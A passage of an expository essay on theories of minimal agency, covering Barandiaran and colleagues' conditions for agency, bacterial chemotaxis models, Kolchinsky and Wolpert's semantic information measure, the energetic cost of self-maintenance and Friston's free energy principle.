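They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
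| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These judgments apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is an agent when making tea, and the kitten becomes one if it mews until its mother comes.

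The gliding bird counts against defining the active source as whatever supplies the energy, since the wind carries the bird. Barandiaran and colleagues add the case of two people in mid-air below a cliff, one of whom dived while the other fell. Gravity supplies the energy for both descents, but only the dive is an action. Statistics about which changes come before which do not help much either, because the two descents are almost the same apart from a split second at the edge.

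Their solution is to look for what changes the terms of the interaction. They write S for the state of the agent, E for the state of its environment and Q for the conditions under which the two affect each other:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each side affects the other. The third adds an asymmetry, because during some interval T the agent's state changes p, one of the conditions of the interaction. For example, the diver's leg muscles push the diver off the rock, which changes the conditions from standing on rock to falling through air. The same movements in the middle of a field would produce only a hop, so what counts as an action depends on the situation as well as the body.

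This definition works well for downhill processes. When a bacterium's channels open in the rain, substances flow out spontaneously, but the state of the membrane has changed how easily they can leave. A boiler's safety valve also meets this condition, though the boiler doesn't meet the other two. Someone who trips over their own feet at the cliff edge meets it too, and only the normativity condition distinguishes that person from the diver.

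Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses whether to treat something as a condition of the interaction or as a variable within it. An agent's surroundings also change these conditions, as when the wind drops under a gliding bird. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that an agent changes the conditions "systematically and repeatedly", which makes the asymmetry between agent and surroundings a matter of degree.

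In their full definition, an agent is a self-sustaining network of processes that changes its interaction with its environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes. The definition applies to one kind of interaction at a time. Read literally, it makes a salmon an agent when dodging a bear but perhaps not when leaping up a waterfall on its way to spawn and die. The leap would count as agency if the migration it sustains were one of the processes that make up the salmon, but on that reading so would almost any persistent behaviour, including a tremor.

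### Adaptivity and regulation

Bare self-maintenance is all or nothing. A system either keeps producing itself or it doesn't, so nothing in the idea makes one way of being alive better than another. In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, one of the three authors of "Defining Agency", proposed adding *adaptivity*. A system is adaptive if, in some circumstances, it regulates its own states and its relation to its surroundings so that, when it gets close enough to the limits of its viability:

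1. it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from those that lead away, and acts on them accordingly;
2. it turns the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or brings them closer to being safe, before it reaches the limit.

A person whose temperature is rising starts to sweat several degrees before the heat would be fatal. A spore's tough coat also protects it from heat, but the coat does the same thing whatever the temperature, so it makes the spore robust but not adaptive.

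Barandiaran and Egbert object that "close enough" and "tendencies" are too vague to measure, which is partly why they built their model. The word "distinguishes" need only mean that the system responds differently to the two kinds of tendency, as sweat glands do, though it could suggest that the system has a mind.

Alvaro Moreno and colleagues make a similar demand. According to Fulda, they divide an autonomous system into a constitutive side, which is closure of constraints, and an interactive side, which is agency. A system with this closure becomes an agent when it manages its exchange with its surroundings so as to maintain its organisation. Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno's simplest example is a cell that pumps ions against their gradients and adjusts what its membrane lets through. A pump that always ran at the same rate would help maintain the cell without regulating anything. By contrast,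 when the water around *E. coli* suddenly becomes saltier, the bacterium takes up potassium, which draws water back in. If such regulation is enough for agency, an agent doesn't have to move.

These requirements exclude hurricanes, which do no such regulating, and thermostats, which regulate a room's temperature but not the conditions of their own existence.

### How a bacterium steers

Most of these authors treat *chemotaxis*, movement towards or away from chemicals, as the standard example of minimal agency. *E. coli* steers by changing how often it breaks off a fairly straight run to tumble, which points it in a new direction more or less at random:

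1. Receptors on the cell's surface control an enzyme that attaches phosphate to a small protein called CheY.
2. CheY with phosphate binds to the motors that turn the flagella, the cell's propellers. It makes them more likely to turn clockwise, and the cell tumbles.
3. When more sugar or amino acid binds to the receptors, the enzyme slows down. Less CheY carries phosphate, so the cell runs for longer.
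4. Within seconds to minutes, other enzymes modify the receptors and restore their earlier activity. The cell therefore responds to a rise in concentration and not to a high level as such.

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler concluded that this steering does not depend on metabolism. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot use and ignores some that it uses extensively. Some mutants no longer swim towards a chemical but can still use it.

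Adler's result is a problem for the three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the agent as a whole must do the regulating. In their view, a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts like an external constraint. The steering Adler described seems to be such a subsystem, so on a strict reading the best-known example of a minimal agent might not be one. The bacterium in Barandiaran and colleagues' table is different, because its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism.

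Later experiments make this less clear. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, review evidence that metabolism steers some bacteria. *Azospirillum brasilense* swims only towards chemicals it can use, and if an experimenter blocks its ability to use one of them, it stops swimming towards that chemical but still swims towards the others. Even *E. coli* can perform some chemotaxis after researchers remove most of the usual signalling pathway.

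### Steering by metabolism

Egbert and colleagues then simulated bacteria with no sensors. Each contains a catalyst that steadily decays and uses an energy source to turn raw material into more of itself. The chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. A well-fed bacterium therefore tumbles on the spot, while a hungry one runs and wanders until it happens on somewhere better.

The researchers spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square 200 units wide and varied what it contained. They compared the results with laboratory findings, mostly on *A. brasilense*:

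- *One source of food.* The bacteria gathered around it.
- *A second food everywhere.* They no longer gathered around the first, because they could live well where they were. Real bacteria also lose interest in an attractant when they have other food.
- *Two foods in different corners.* The bacteria gathered at both. When the researchers added a chemical that blocked the use of one food, the bacteria left that corner but stayed in the other.
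- *A poison.* Bacteria in evenly spread food moved away from a chemical that interfered with their metabolism.

Two further experiments went beyond reproducing known findings. In one, a food on the right of the square attracted only bacteria that had already picked up a second ingredient on the left. In the other, the two ingredients increased in different directions and there was a patch of poison. The bacteria gathered where the combination best supported their metabolism, rather than where either ingredient was most concentrated. A cell with separate sensors would need another mechanism to weigh these influences against each other, but here the metabolism combines them automatically.

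The simulation shows how little machinery flexible behaviour requires. It is weaker evidence that the bacteria act on norms of their own. Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the effects they were interested in. They also made the bacteria tumble more when they had more catalyst. With the opposite rule, the bacteria would be just as sensitive to their own metabolism but would settle where they were starving. So sensitivity to one's own condition does not by itself make a response the right one.

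### Gradients as stand-ins for value

The cells in Barandiaran and Egbert's model steer instead by whether food is increasing, and their metabolism doesn't influence their movement. This works because more food is always better in that model, so the food gradient serves as a proxy for whether the cell is moving towards viability. Barandiaran and Egbert say that such a cell follows its norms "blindly", and they ask whether it can be an agent. They add that their model cell covers only normativity and arguably fails the other two conditions.

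A proxy can mislead, as when *E. coli* swims towards a chemical it cannot use. But a cell that attends only to its metabolism has problems too, since it may react only after it has begun to starve. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two approaches in a model where too much metabolism is also fatal, because the cell bursts. He tested four rules:

1. Keep food near a target level.
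2. Seek food when the metabolism is below a target level, and avoid it when it is above.
3. Seek food when the metabolism is shrinking, and avoid it when it is growing.
4. Switch between the first rule and the third.

Each of the first three rules let the cell die from some starting conditions that it could have survived. The first rule can fail because a food level that keeps a healthy cell going may be too low for a weakened one. The shrinking cell described earlier, for example, needed F above 2.15, although 1.4 would have been plenty for a cell with more metabolism. The cell survived from more starting conditions with the switching rule than with any of the others. Part of this advantage may come from the rule having six adjustable settings instead of two, but the result suggests why *E. coli* might use both kinds of steering.

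If agency requires steering by one's own metabolism, it depends on biochemical details that nobody can see by watching a bacterium swim, and a bacterium might be an agent when it responds to some chemicals but not others. If following a proxy is enough, something has to make the proxy a good one. In bacteria, natural selection did this, so the norm a cell follows comes as much from its ancestors' history as from its own precarious existence.

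## Measuring agency by what information does for survival

A bacterium that follows a sugar gradient survives because its movements match where the food is. In 2018 Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a way to measure how much such matches contribute to a system's survival, and suggested that the result could measure agency. This is the most explicit formal proposal of its kind, because anyone who accepts the definitions can calculate a score for a system whose behaviour is known well enough. It expresses both information and survival in bits, which is possible because physicists found a link between information and work.

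### Maxwell's demon and Landauer's principle

In 1867 Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a door between two boxes of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one box warms, the other cools, and an engine could run on the temperature difference. *Maxwell's demon* seems to break the second law of thermodynamics just by knowing how fast the molecules are moving.

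In 1929 the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a box with a single molecule in it. The demon slides a partition into the middle and finds out which half the molecule is in. This is one *bit* of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The demon can now attach a weight on the correct side and let the molecule push the partition into the empty half. As the molecule does so, it takes in heat from the surroundings and does this much work:

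W = kT ln 2

At 298 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or the 1.7 kilojoules a mole of gas yields when it doubles in volume, divided by the number of molecules in a mole. A demon that guessed the side would be wrong half the time and gain nothing on average.

The demon has to record each answer and eventually clear its memory. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that clearing a memory must release a minimum amount of heat. A one-bit memory could be in either of two states before the demon clears it and is in a known state afterwards, so its entropy falls by one bit, and entropy must rise somewhere else to compensate. In the general form of *Landauer's principle* that Kolchinsky and Wolpert use, any process that lowers a system's entropy by n bits at temperature T must release at least nkT ln 2 of heat. Clearing the memory therefore takes at least as much work as the demon gained,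 so the second law holds.

This minimum energy per bit is tiny even for a cell. At 50 kilojoules per mole, one ATP molecule supplies about 29 times as much. But a bit can yield far more energy than it requires. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a hamburger that contains a million joules and is in one of two places, when there is time to visit only one. Someone without the bit that gives its location misses it half the time, and so loses 500,000 joules on average.

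### Which information matters

Information theory measures how strongly two things correlate, whether or not the correlation matters to either of them. The dust on a bird's feathers, for instance, carries information about the tree it slept in, but this does nothing for the bird. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call all such correlation *syntactic information*. They reserve the term *semantic information* for the part that a system needs in order to go on existing. Their definitions build on one another:

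1. *System, environment and timescale.* A researcher divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, and chooses a length of time τ and the probabilities of the various starting states.
2. *Initial information.* The mutual information between X and Y at the start is I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / p(x)p(y)]. It is zero if knowing the state of one would not help anyone to guess the state of the other.
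3. *Viability.* This is the negative of the system's entropy at time τ, V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If the system could be in any of 2ⁿ equally likely states by then, its viability is −n bits.
4. *Scrambling.* The researcher pairs systems with environments at random, which destroys the correlations, and lets events run as before. A partial scrambling destroys only some of the correlations, by treating certain states of the environment as if they were the same.
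5. *Value of information.* This is the viability lost through full scrambling, ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).
6. *Semantic information.* This is the smallest amount of information that a partial scrambling can leave in place without changing the viability. Dividing it by the initial information gives the *semantic efficiency*.
7. *Thermodynamic multiplier.* This is the value of the information divided by its amount, κ = ΔV/I. By Landauer's principle, acquiring I bits takes at least as much work as lowering the system's entropy by I bits, so information with a multiplier above 1 is worth more than its minimum cost.

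Low entropy represents survival here because living things are alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their matter. For *E. coli*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate of one arrangement in 2^46,000,000. When a system's entropy is high, its probability is spread over so many states that little of it can fall on the few in which the system is alive. For example, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and is alive in 2¹⁰ of them, then at an entropy of 55 bits its chance of being alive is at most about (100 − 55)/(100 − 10), or one half.

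These definitions cover information that a system has at the start, such as a bird's memory of where it hid its food. A swimming bacterium relies mainly on information that it picks up as it goes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure this second kind with *transfer entropy*, which is how much the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state when the system's present state is already known.

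Kolchinsky and Wolpert then suggest using semantic information to measure agency, so that a system that scores higher counts as more of an autonomous agent. They leave open whether the measure should be the amount of this information, its value or the multiplier.

### A model of an agent looking for food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert try out the definitions on a simulated agent that lives on a line of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and the food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has a target, which initially matches the food's location, and moves towards that target one location at a time. It eats as soon as it is within one location of the food. If it has not eaten after five steps, it dies.

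The initial information is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, but only some of it affects the agent's survival. Food at location 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so the agent eats even if it confuses these locations with one another. It does need to distinguish food at 1, food within reach and food at 5. These cases have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so their entropy is 1.37 bits. The semantic efficiency is therefore 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

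Full scrambling gives the agent a random target, so the agent misses the food in 6 of the 25 combinations of target and food, for example when the food is at 5 and the target is at 1. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assign the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, to represent the many ways of being dead, so a 24 per cent chance of death should lower the agent's viability by roughly 24 bits. Their program gives a drop of 22.1 bits, which makes the multiplier 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5.

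They also simulated an agent that has the same information but moves away from its target:

| | Agent that seeks food | Agent that flees food |
|---|---|---|
| Initial information (bits) | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Semantic information (bits) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Value of information (bits) | 22.1 | −13.7 |
| Thermodynamic multiplier | 9.5 | −5.9 |

The fleeing agent would live longer if it knew less. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider it an advantage of their theory that it allows for harmful information. But the two agents have the same amount of semantic information, so that amount cannot measure agency if agents are supposed to act on their own behalf.

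LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, prove a similar point about controllers. Their controller has to match a random yes-or-no challenge. Its sensor and actuator are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its memory is wrong 5 per cent of the time. It succeeds in 78.8 per cent of cases. A controller that reverses every action passes on exactly as much information at each stage but succeeds in only 21.2 per cent.

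The value of information distinguishes the two agents on the line, but it depends heavily on the 100 bits assigned to death. With 1,000 bits, the value would be about ten times as high, although the agent would behave the same way. This makes it hard to compare different kinds of system. An elephant that finds water would be rated as far more of an agent than a bacterium that finds sugar, mainly because an elephant has more atoms that can become disordered. The multiplier has the same problem, since it is the value divided by the initial information.

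The 1.37 bits of semantic information are what this particular agent needs, given how it chooses its targets, not the least that any agent could get by on. An agent that headed for location 5 when the food was there, and for location 1 otherwise, would always eat and need only 0.72 bits.

### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply the test informally to three cases:

- *Rocks in fields, over a year.* Moving rocks to one another's fields hardly changes how many of them crumble. The value of their information is very low.
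- *Hurricanes over the Caribbean in summer, over an hour.* Moving hurricanes to other places with a warm ocean and a cool atmosphere makes little difference to them, so the value is low again.
- *Birds that have hidden food in a forest, over a year.* Birds moved to random surroundings cannot find their stores, and more of them die. The value is high.

Viability alone cannot be the measure of agency. A rock stays in much the same state for years and so has very high viability, but this does not depend on any information. The same reasoning excludes a thermostat, which has information about the temperature of a room but would last just as long without it.

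The comparison between the hurricane and the bird is fair only if both move to surroundings as good as the ones they left. Kolchinsky and Wolpert ensure this for the hurricane but not for the bird. Their conclusion holds anyway, because a hurricane moved to an equally warm sea would lose nothing, while a bird moved to an equally rich forest would still look for food in the wrong places.

The result depends on the choice of starting states. Suppose an otherwise cold sea has one patch of warm water, in either the east or the west, and every storm starts over that patch. Scrambling would put half the storms over cold water, where they would die within days. A storm's position would then count as valuable information, although the storm does nothing with it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could make their choices less subjective by looking for the boundary, timescale and starting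 states that give the highest score. But that search would favour arrangements like this one, and so make hurricanes look more like agents.

Transfer entropy handles the storm better. The warm water's location can already be inferred from the storm's position, so the sea adds no new information and there is nothing to scramble. However, this measure also leaves out the bird's memory of its stores, which the example was meant to illustrate.

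The score also depends on the timescale. A dormant spore scores no better than a rock over a day, but it may score much better over ten years, because it revives in response to nutrients and a spore that revived at random would usually starve. Likewise, a person asleep in a safe bed may need no information about the world to survive the next hour, but will need a great deal to survive the next month.

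### Who decides what counts as surviving?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories in which a scientist assigns a system its goal, but acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function in their own theory. They consider this less arbitrary for two reasons. First, a viability function has to make sense for any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, while a goal such as making money applies only to a few. Second, a system almost always has to exist to pursue any other goal. They hope researchers will eventually be able to derive the function from a system's own dynamics.

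Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), including Kolchinsky, go further in their review *The Physics of Life* and say that viability emerges from the dynamics of the system and its environment rather than being imposed from outside. Those dynamics do determine how long a system lasts, but only once somebody has defined what counts as lasting, and researchers have defined it differently. Some have used a system's expected lifetime and others the area it covers. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) uses channel capacity, the most information that a communication system can carry. This measures how well a device does its job, which is the kind of outside goal that the theory was meant to avoid.

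Negative entropy is a general measure of survival but often a poor one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so by this measure a system could turn from one into the other without losing any viability. Freezing also lowers entropy, so a bird that flew into an industrial freezer and died could score as more viable than before. A healthy flock that scatters over a forest has higher entropy than one that always sits on the same branch, so it would score as less viable.

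The alternatives also have problems. One alternative is the probability that the system is in a state in which it can still maintain itself, but nobody can list these states even for *E. coli*. Another is the system's distance from equilibrium, measured by how much work it could do while reaching it. This has no clear meaning for a Bénard cell, which is in contact with both a hot surface and a cold one and so has no single equilibrium to approach.

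### The least energy that upkeep takes

A rock keeps its low entropy almost for free, while most of what is in a cell would soon break down without a supply of energy. Horowitz, Zhou and England (2017), in *Minimum energetic cost to maintain a target nonequilibrium state*, calculated the least that such upkeep can cost. Their simplest case is a protein that is either in a working state or in a clumped state with lower energy. Left alone, it would mostly be clumped. A cell can use ATP to pull clumped proteins apart, and the power this takes is at least

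P = kT × J × (ln ρ + ΔE/kT)

Here ρ is the ratio of working to clumped proteins that the cell maintains, ΔE is the energy difference between the two states, and J is the net rate at which proteins would clump without help.

Suppose ΔE is 5kT, a working protein clumps about once an hour, and the cell keeps 99 per cent of its proteins working. The cell then needs at least about 9.5kT per protein per hour, or roughly half an ATP. Keeping 99.9 per cent working raises this minimum only to about 11.9kT. The rate of clumping makes much more difference, since a protein that clumps a tenth as often needs a tenth as much energy. This is why a spore, whose parts decay very slowly, can last for years on almost no energy.

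Likewise, holding any system away from equilibrium at constant temperature requires supplying free energy at least as fast as the system would start to lose it if the supply stopped, just as someone in a leaking boat has to bail at least as fast as the water comes in. *Information-theoretic bound on the entropy production to maintain a classical nonequilibrium distribution* (Horowitz and England, 2017) extended this result to further methods of control.

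Keeping a molecule in place can take a lot of energy. Horowitz and colleagues considered a small protein that a cell keeps within a cube one micrometre wide, with no membrane around the cube and nothing inside it for the protein to stick to. The protein diffuses away so quickly that the cell would have to use about 100 ATP per second to keep it there. That is between 1 and 100 times the rate at which fast-growing microbes give off heat per protein. A membrane would slow the escape and so greatly reduce the energy needed, which is one reason cells benefit from building constraints.

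The energy required also depends on the method. If someone could change the energies of the two states so that the working one became the equilibrium state, keeping proteins in it would take no energy after the initial input.

These minimum energy requirements are the same for agents and non-agents. A refrigerator has to make up for the heat that leaks into it, just as a cell has to make up for its decay, so the energy required does not show which of them is an agent. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) therefore adds the condition that a persisting pattern is an agent only if it includes whatever regulates it. According to its abstract, regulation in large systems always dissipates energy under Landauer's principle, whereas an isolated atom persists at equilibrium without doing so.

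### Foragers with faulty sensors

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applied Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory to something closer to an animal, a simulated forager. The forager moves across a square in a straight line, burning fuel at a constant rate. It turns towards food when it senses it, which it can do from up to four units away, and collects it from one unit away. Each piece of food adds a tenth of a full tank, and the forager dies when its tank is empty.

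Sowinski and colleagues defined viability as the forager's expected lifetime and scrambled its information by adding a random error to the direction it took. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors had almost no effect on the forager's lifetime, but it fell steeply beyond a point the researchers call the *semantic threshold*.

The threshold follows from geometry. A forager that heads for food four units away, at the edge of its sensing range, will still pass within one unit of it if its direction is off by no more than 14.5 degrees. Knowing a direction to within 14.5 degrees either way takes log₂(360/29), or about 3.6 bits. With less information the forager starts to miss the food, while more only shortens its path slightly. The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed or had it wander at random between meals.

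This result is clearer than the one for the line of five locations, because expected lifetime doesn't depend on an arbitrary figure for the entropy of death. It shows how many bits the forager can use each time it detects food, but a higher threshold wouldn't necessarily make the forager more of an agent. Reducing the collecting distance from one unit to half a unit would raise the threshold to about 4.6 bits, but only because the forager would have to aim better.

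### Success that needs no information

The forager also illustrates a more basic problem. A faster forager comes across more food by accident. According to Sowinski and colleagues' formula, a forager that starts with half a tank and moves in random directions lives for

0.5/(1 − v/50)

where v is its speed and the unit of time is how long a full tank lasts. At a speed of 20 this is 0.83, at 45 it is 5, and as the speed approaches 50 the forager becomes practically immortal. In such conditions it no longer needs its sensor, so its information has little value. On Kolchinsky and Wolpert's suggestion it would hardly be an agent, although it still turns towards every piece of food it senses.

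More generally, a plan that works in any environment scores zero on this measure. LuValle and colleagues prove that successful regulation requires information about a challenge when the challenge is unpredictable and no fixed response does better than chance. Where a fixed response works, regulation can succeed without information. For example, a cell with a steady supply of food might replace all its parts at a constant rate. It would do a lot of work to maintain itself and would clearly count as self-maintaining under the closure account, but scrambling its information about its surroundings would do it no harm.

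Such a cell could be called self-maintaining but not an agent, as López-Díaz and Gershenson say of a cell that senses nothing. That answer is less convincing for an animal that senses and acts but lives in easy conditions. A well-fed cat stalking a toy has plenty of information about the toy, but would live just as long without that information.

The difficulty arises partly because the test counts only information about the outside world. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could also scramble the information that one part of a system has about another, which would capture processes that keep conditions inside a body stable. They also consider scrambling the information that the environment has about the system. For example, an artificial pancreas measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If it counts as part of the environment, the person's survival depends on information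 that the environment has about them.

### Daisies and real bacteria

Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, applied the theory to a whole biosphere, using a model of an imaginary planet where black and white daisies grow. Black daisies absorb light and warm the planet, white ones reflect light and cool it, and together they keep the temperature suitable for daisies as the planet's star grows brighter. The researchers added random flickering to the star, treated the daisies as the agent, and defined viability as the share of the habitable land that daisies covered.

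Viability jumped when the mutual information between the daisies and their environment reached about 2.5 bits, and again at about 3.5, out of a maximum of 4.64. The exact numbers depend on how finely the researchers divided the data. More importantly, they left out the scrambling because it would have taken too much computation, so the jumps are only correlations. We would expect such a correlation even if information did nothing for the daisies, because the number of daisies on a bare planet is always zero, and a number that never changes has no mutual information with anything.

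*A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) estimates transfer entropy in real organisms, using the recorded paths of bacteria, worms and flies. Explaining how well they navigate required counting information flow in both directions, from the surroundings to the organism's movements and from those movements to what it senses next. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), Maurizio Magarini reported that in his models of bacterial chemotaxis, viability followed transfer entropy more closely than mutual information, and the bacteria could survive best without maximising mutual information.

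*Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) discusses a finding by Mattingly and colleagues that *E. coli* uses only about one per cent of the information available to it about a chemical gradient. The paper argues that the cell still moves in the right direction because errors tend to cancel out over many runs and tumbles. If so, the number of bits a bacterium uses is a poor measure of how well it steers.

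None of these studies scrambles the information of living cells and counts the survivors. A similar experiment could compare normal bacteria with mutants that swim normally but cannot sense chemicals. The mutants should do as well as normal bacteria in a well-stirred flask, where food is spread evenly, but worse where food is patchy. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, a normal bacterium would then be an agent in the patchy surroundings but hardly one in the flask, even though it has the same receptors and motors in both.

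## The free energy principle as an account of self-maintenance

Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat a system as more viable when it is likely to be in only a few of its possible states. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the similar idea that a living thing keeps its temperature, salt concentrations and other variables within a small part of their possible range. If it lasts, it must be avoiding states that would be surprising for a thing of its kind. Nave quotes his 2012 summary, "avoid surprises and you will last longer".

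Friston's *free energy principle* puts the idea into mathematics. Under this principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy, as if it were working out the causes of what it senses. Friston introduced it about twenty years ago as an account of the brain and later extended it to anything that keeps its structure over time. If the principle is correct, perception, action and self-maintenance are examples of the same process.

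### From random motion to inference

In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) derives the free energy principle from three assumptions. A pendulum hanging in thick oil illustrates the first two.

The first assumption is *random dynamics*. The state z of a system and its surroundings changes through a regular flow, f(z), plus random noise. For the pendulum, z is its angle. Gravity pulls the pendulum back towards the vertical, and collisions with oil molecules jostle it.

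The second is a *steady state*, usually one away from equilibrium. The system keeps moving, but the probability of finding it in each state, p(z), stays the same. Together, these two assumptions link the flow to the probabilities:

f(z) = (Γ + Q) ∇ ln p(z)

The gradient ∇ ln p(z) points in the direction in which the log probability rises fastest. Γ measures the strength of the noise, and the flow term containing Γ carries the system towards more probable states, offsetting the scattering caused by the noise. The term containing Q circulates the system among equally probable states.

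The quantity −ln p is called *surprisal*, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the pendulum typically strays about one degree from the vertical, its surprisal is 4.5 nats higher at three degrees than at zero, so surprisal falls when gravity pulls the pendulum back.

The third assumption is a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that statistically separates a system's internal states from the external states around it. In a bacterium, the blanket might consist of *sensory* states, such as those of its receptors, and *active* states, such as those of its flagella. The internal and external states may correlate, but only through the blanket:

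p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

For example, a heater is on more often in cold weather, but someone who already knows the position of the thermostat's switch learns nothing more about whether the heater is on by checking the weather.

De Vries derives the principle's main mathematical result from these assumptions, that internal and active states tend to change in ways that reduce surprisal. The last step is to interpret internal states as beliefs. Since they correlate with external states, one can pair each internal state with a set of probabilities for what is outside. The temperature at the centre of a stone, for example, could serve as an estimate of the recent weather. De Vries says the dynamics do not require this interpretation.

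In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston agrees that the mathematics allows more than one reading, but denies that the inferential reading is only approximate. An astronomer can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. He thinks inference likewise describes the brain exactly at a suitable scale.

### Variational free energy

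Let o be what a system senses, s the external state that caused it, p(s, o) a model of how the two go together, and q(s) the current belief about s. The variational free energy is

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)]

which is equal to

F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s | o)]

The first term of the second formula is the surprisal of what the system senses. The other term measures how far the belief is from the correct one and is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal. This bound is useful because calculating surprisal directly means summing over every possible external state. De Vries points out that 80 unknowns with ten possible values each give 10⁸⁰ combinations.

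Suppose a lizard spends 80 per cent of its mornings in the sun. Its skin is warm 90 per cent of the time in the sun and 20 per cent of the time in the shade. Now its skin is cool, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.24, and so a surprisal of 1.43 nats. F can fall in two ways:

- *Perception.* If the lizard's belief is still that it has an 80 per cent chance of being in the sun, F is 1.89. If the belief changes to the correct value, one in three, F falls to 1.43. No other belief gives a lower value.
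- *Action.* If the lizard moves into the sun and its skin warms up, F can fall to 0.27, because warm skin is much more probable.

Friston and others call this combination of perception and action *active inference*.

F is called a free energy because a third way of writing it, as the average of −ln p(s, o) minus the entropy of q, has the same form as thermodynamic free energy, which is an energy minus temperature times entropy. But the "energy" in F is a negative log probability rather than a physical energy, so F is measured in nats instead of joules. The starving lizard in the sun in this example has a low F but hardly any thermodynamic free energy left in its body. To survive, an organism has to keep its thermodynamic free energy up, so minimising that would have very different results from minimising F.

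### Where the two free energies meet

Friston's early papers often conflated variational and thermodynamic free energy, according to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025). Kenny describes a special case in which the two do coincide. Suppose the model p gives the probabilities that a physical system would have at thermal equilibrium, and something outside the system holds its sensory part fixed. The gap between the system's actual probabilities and the equilibrium ones is then a variational free energy. Multiplied by kT, it is also the thermodynamic free energy that the system loses as heat if it relaxes to equilibrium. At body temperature, one nat of variational free energy corresponds to about 4.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

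Kenny calls this analogy speculative, and it does little to explain self-maintenance. In this case, minimising variational free energy means moving towards equilibrium, as a cooling cup of coffee does, whereas an organism has to do work to stay away from equilibrium.

There may also be a link through the energy needed to change beliefs. A belief needs some physical form, such as a pattern of activity in neurons, and by Landauer's principle erasing a record of it releases a minimum amount of heat. A system that changes its beliefs less might therefore need less energy. But a human brain uses about 20 watts, enough at Landauer's minimum to erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits every second, so this minimum probably explains very little of the brain's energy use.

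McCulloch (2025), in *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition*, goes further and describes a simulated neural network as a dissipative structure that must predict well in order to persist. When McCulloch removed 75 per cent of its connections, the network reorganised itself until its error was within 4.7 times the original level. The recovery is impressive, but the computer that powered the network would have kept running even if the network had predicted badly. Poor predictions can kill a lizard because it has to find its own food and warmth.

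### Pendulums and people

Nave objects that the principle reduces self-maintenance to stability under disturbance, which "pendulums and people alike" can have. The principle therefore cannot distinguish a system that produces itself from one that only returns to the same state after a disturbance.

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had accepted this consequence by 1962. He held that every machine "selects" a state as it settles into equilibrium, and that an organism differs from a pendulum only in how complex this process is. Nave points out that Ashby wanted to remove purpose from explanations of behaviour, whereas many recent writers call a system's predicted states its goals. In her view, these writers must either treat talk of goals as merely a convenient way of speaking or accept that nearly everything has goals.

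A pendulum arguably has no Markov blanket, or at least no interesting internal states. But a stone has an inside and a surface layer that separates it from the weather, and it stays within a narrow range of states for centuries. If its surface is a good enough blanket, the stone fits the description at least as well as a bacterium does, without doing any work to stay in that range.

The equation for the flow shows why the principle has this problem. The Γ term reduces surprisal, and it is present at equilibrium too. In a simple system like the pendulum in oil, only the circulating Q term needs a supply of free energy, and that term leaves surprisal unchanged. So although the principle is meant for systems away from equilibrium, the part of the derivation that supports the inferential reading applies equally well to systems that use no energy.

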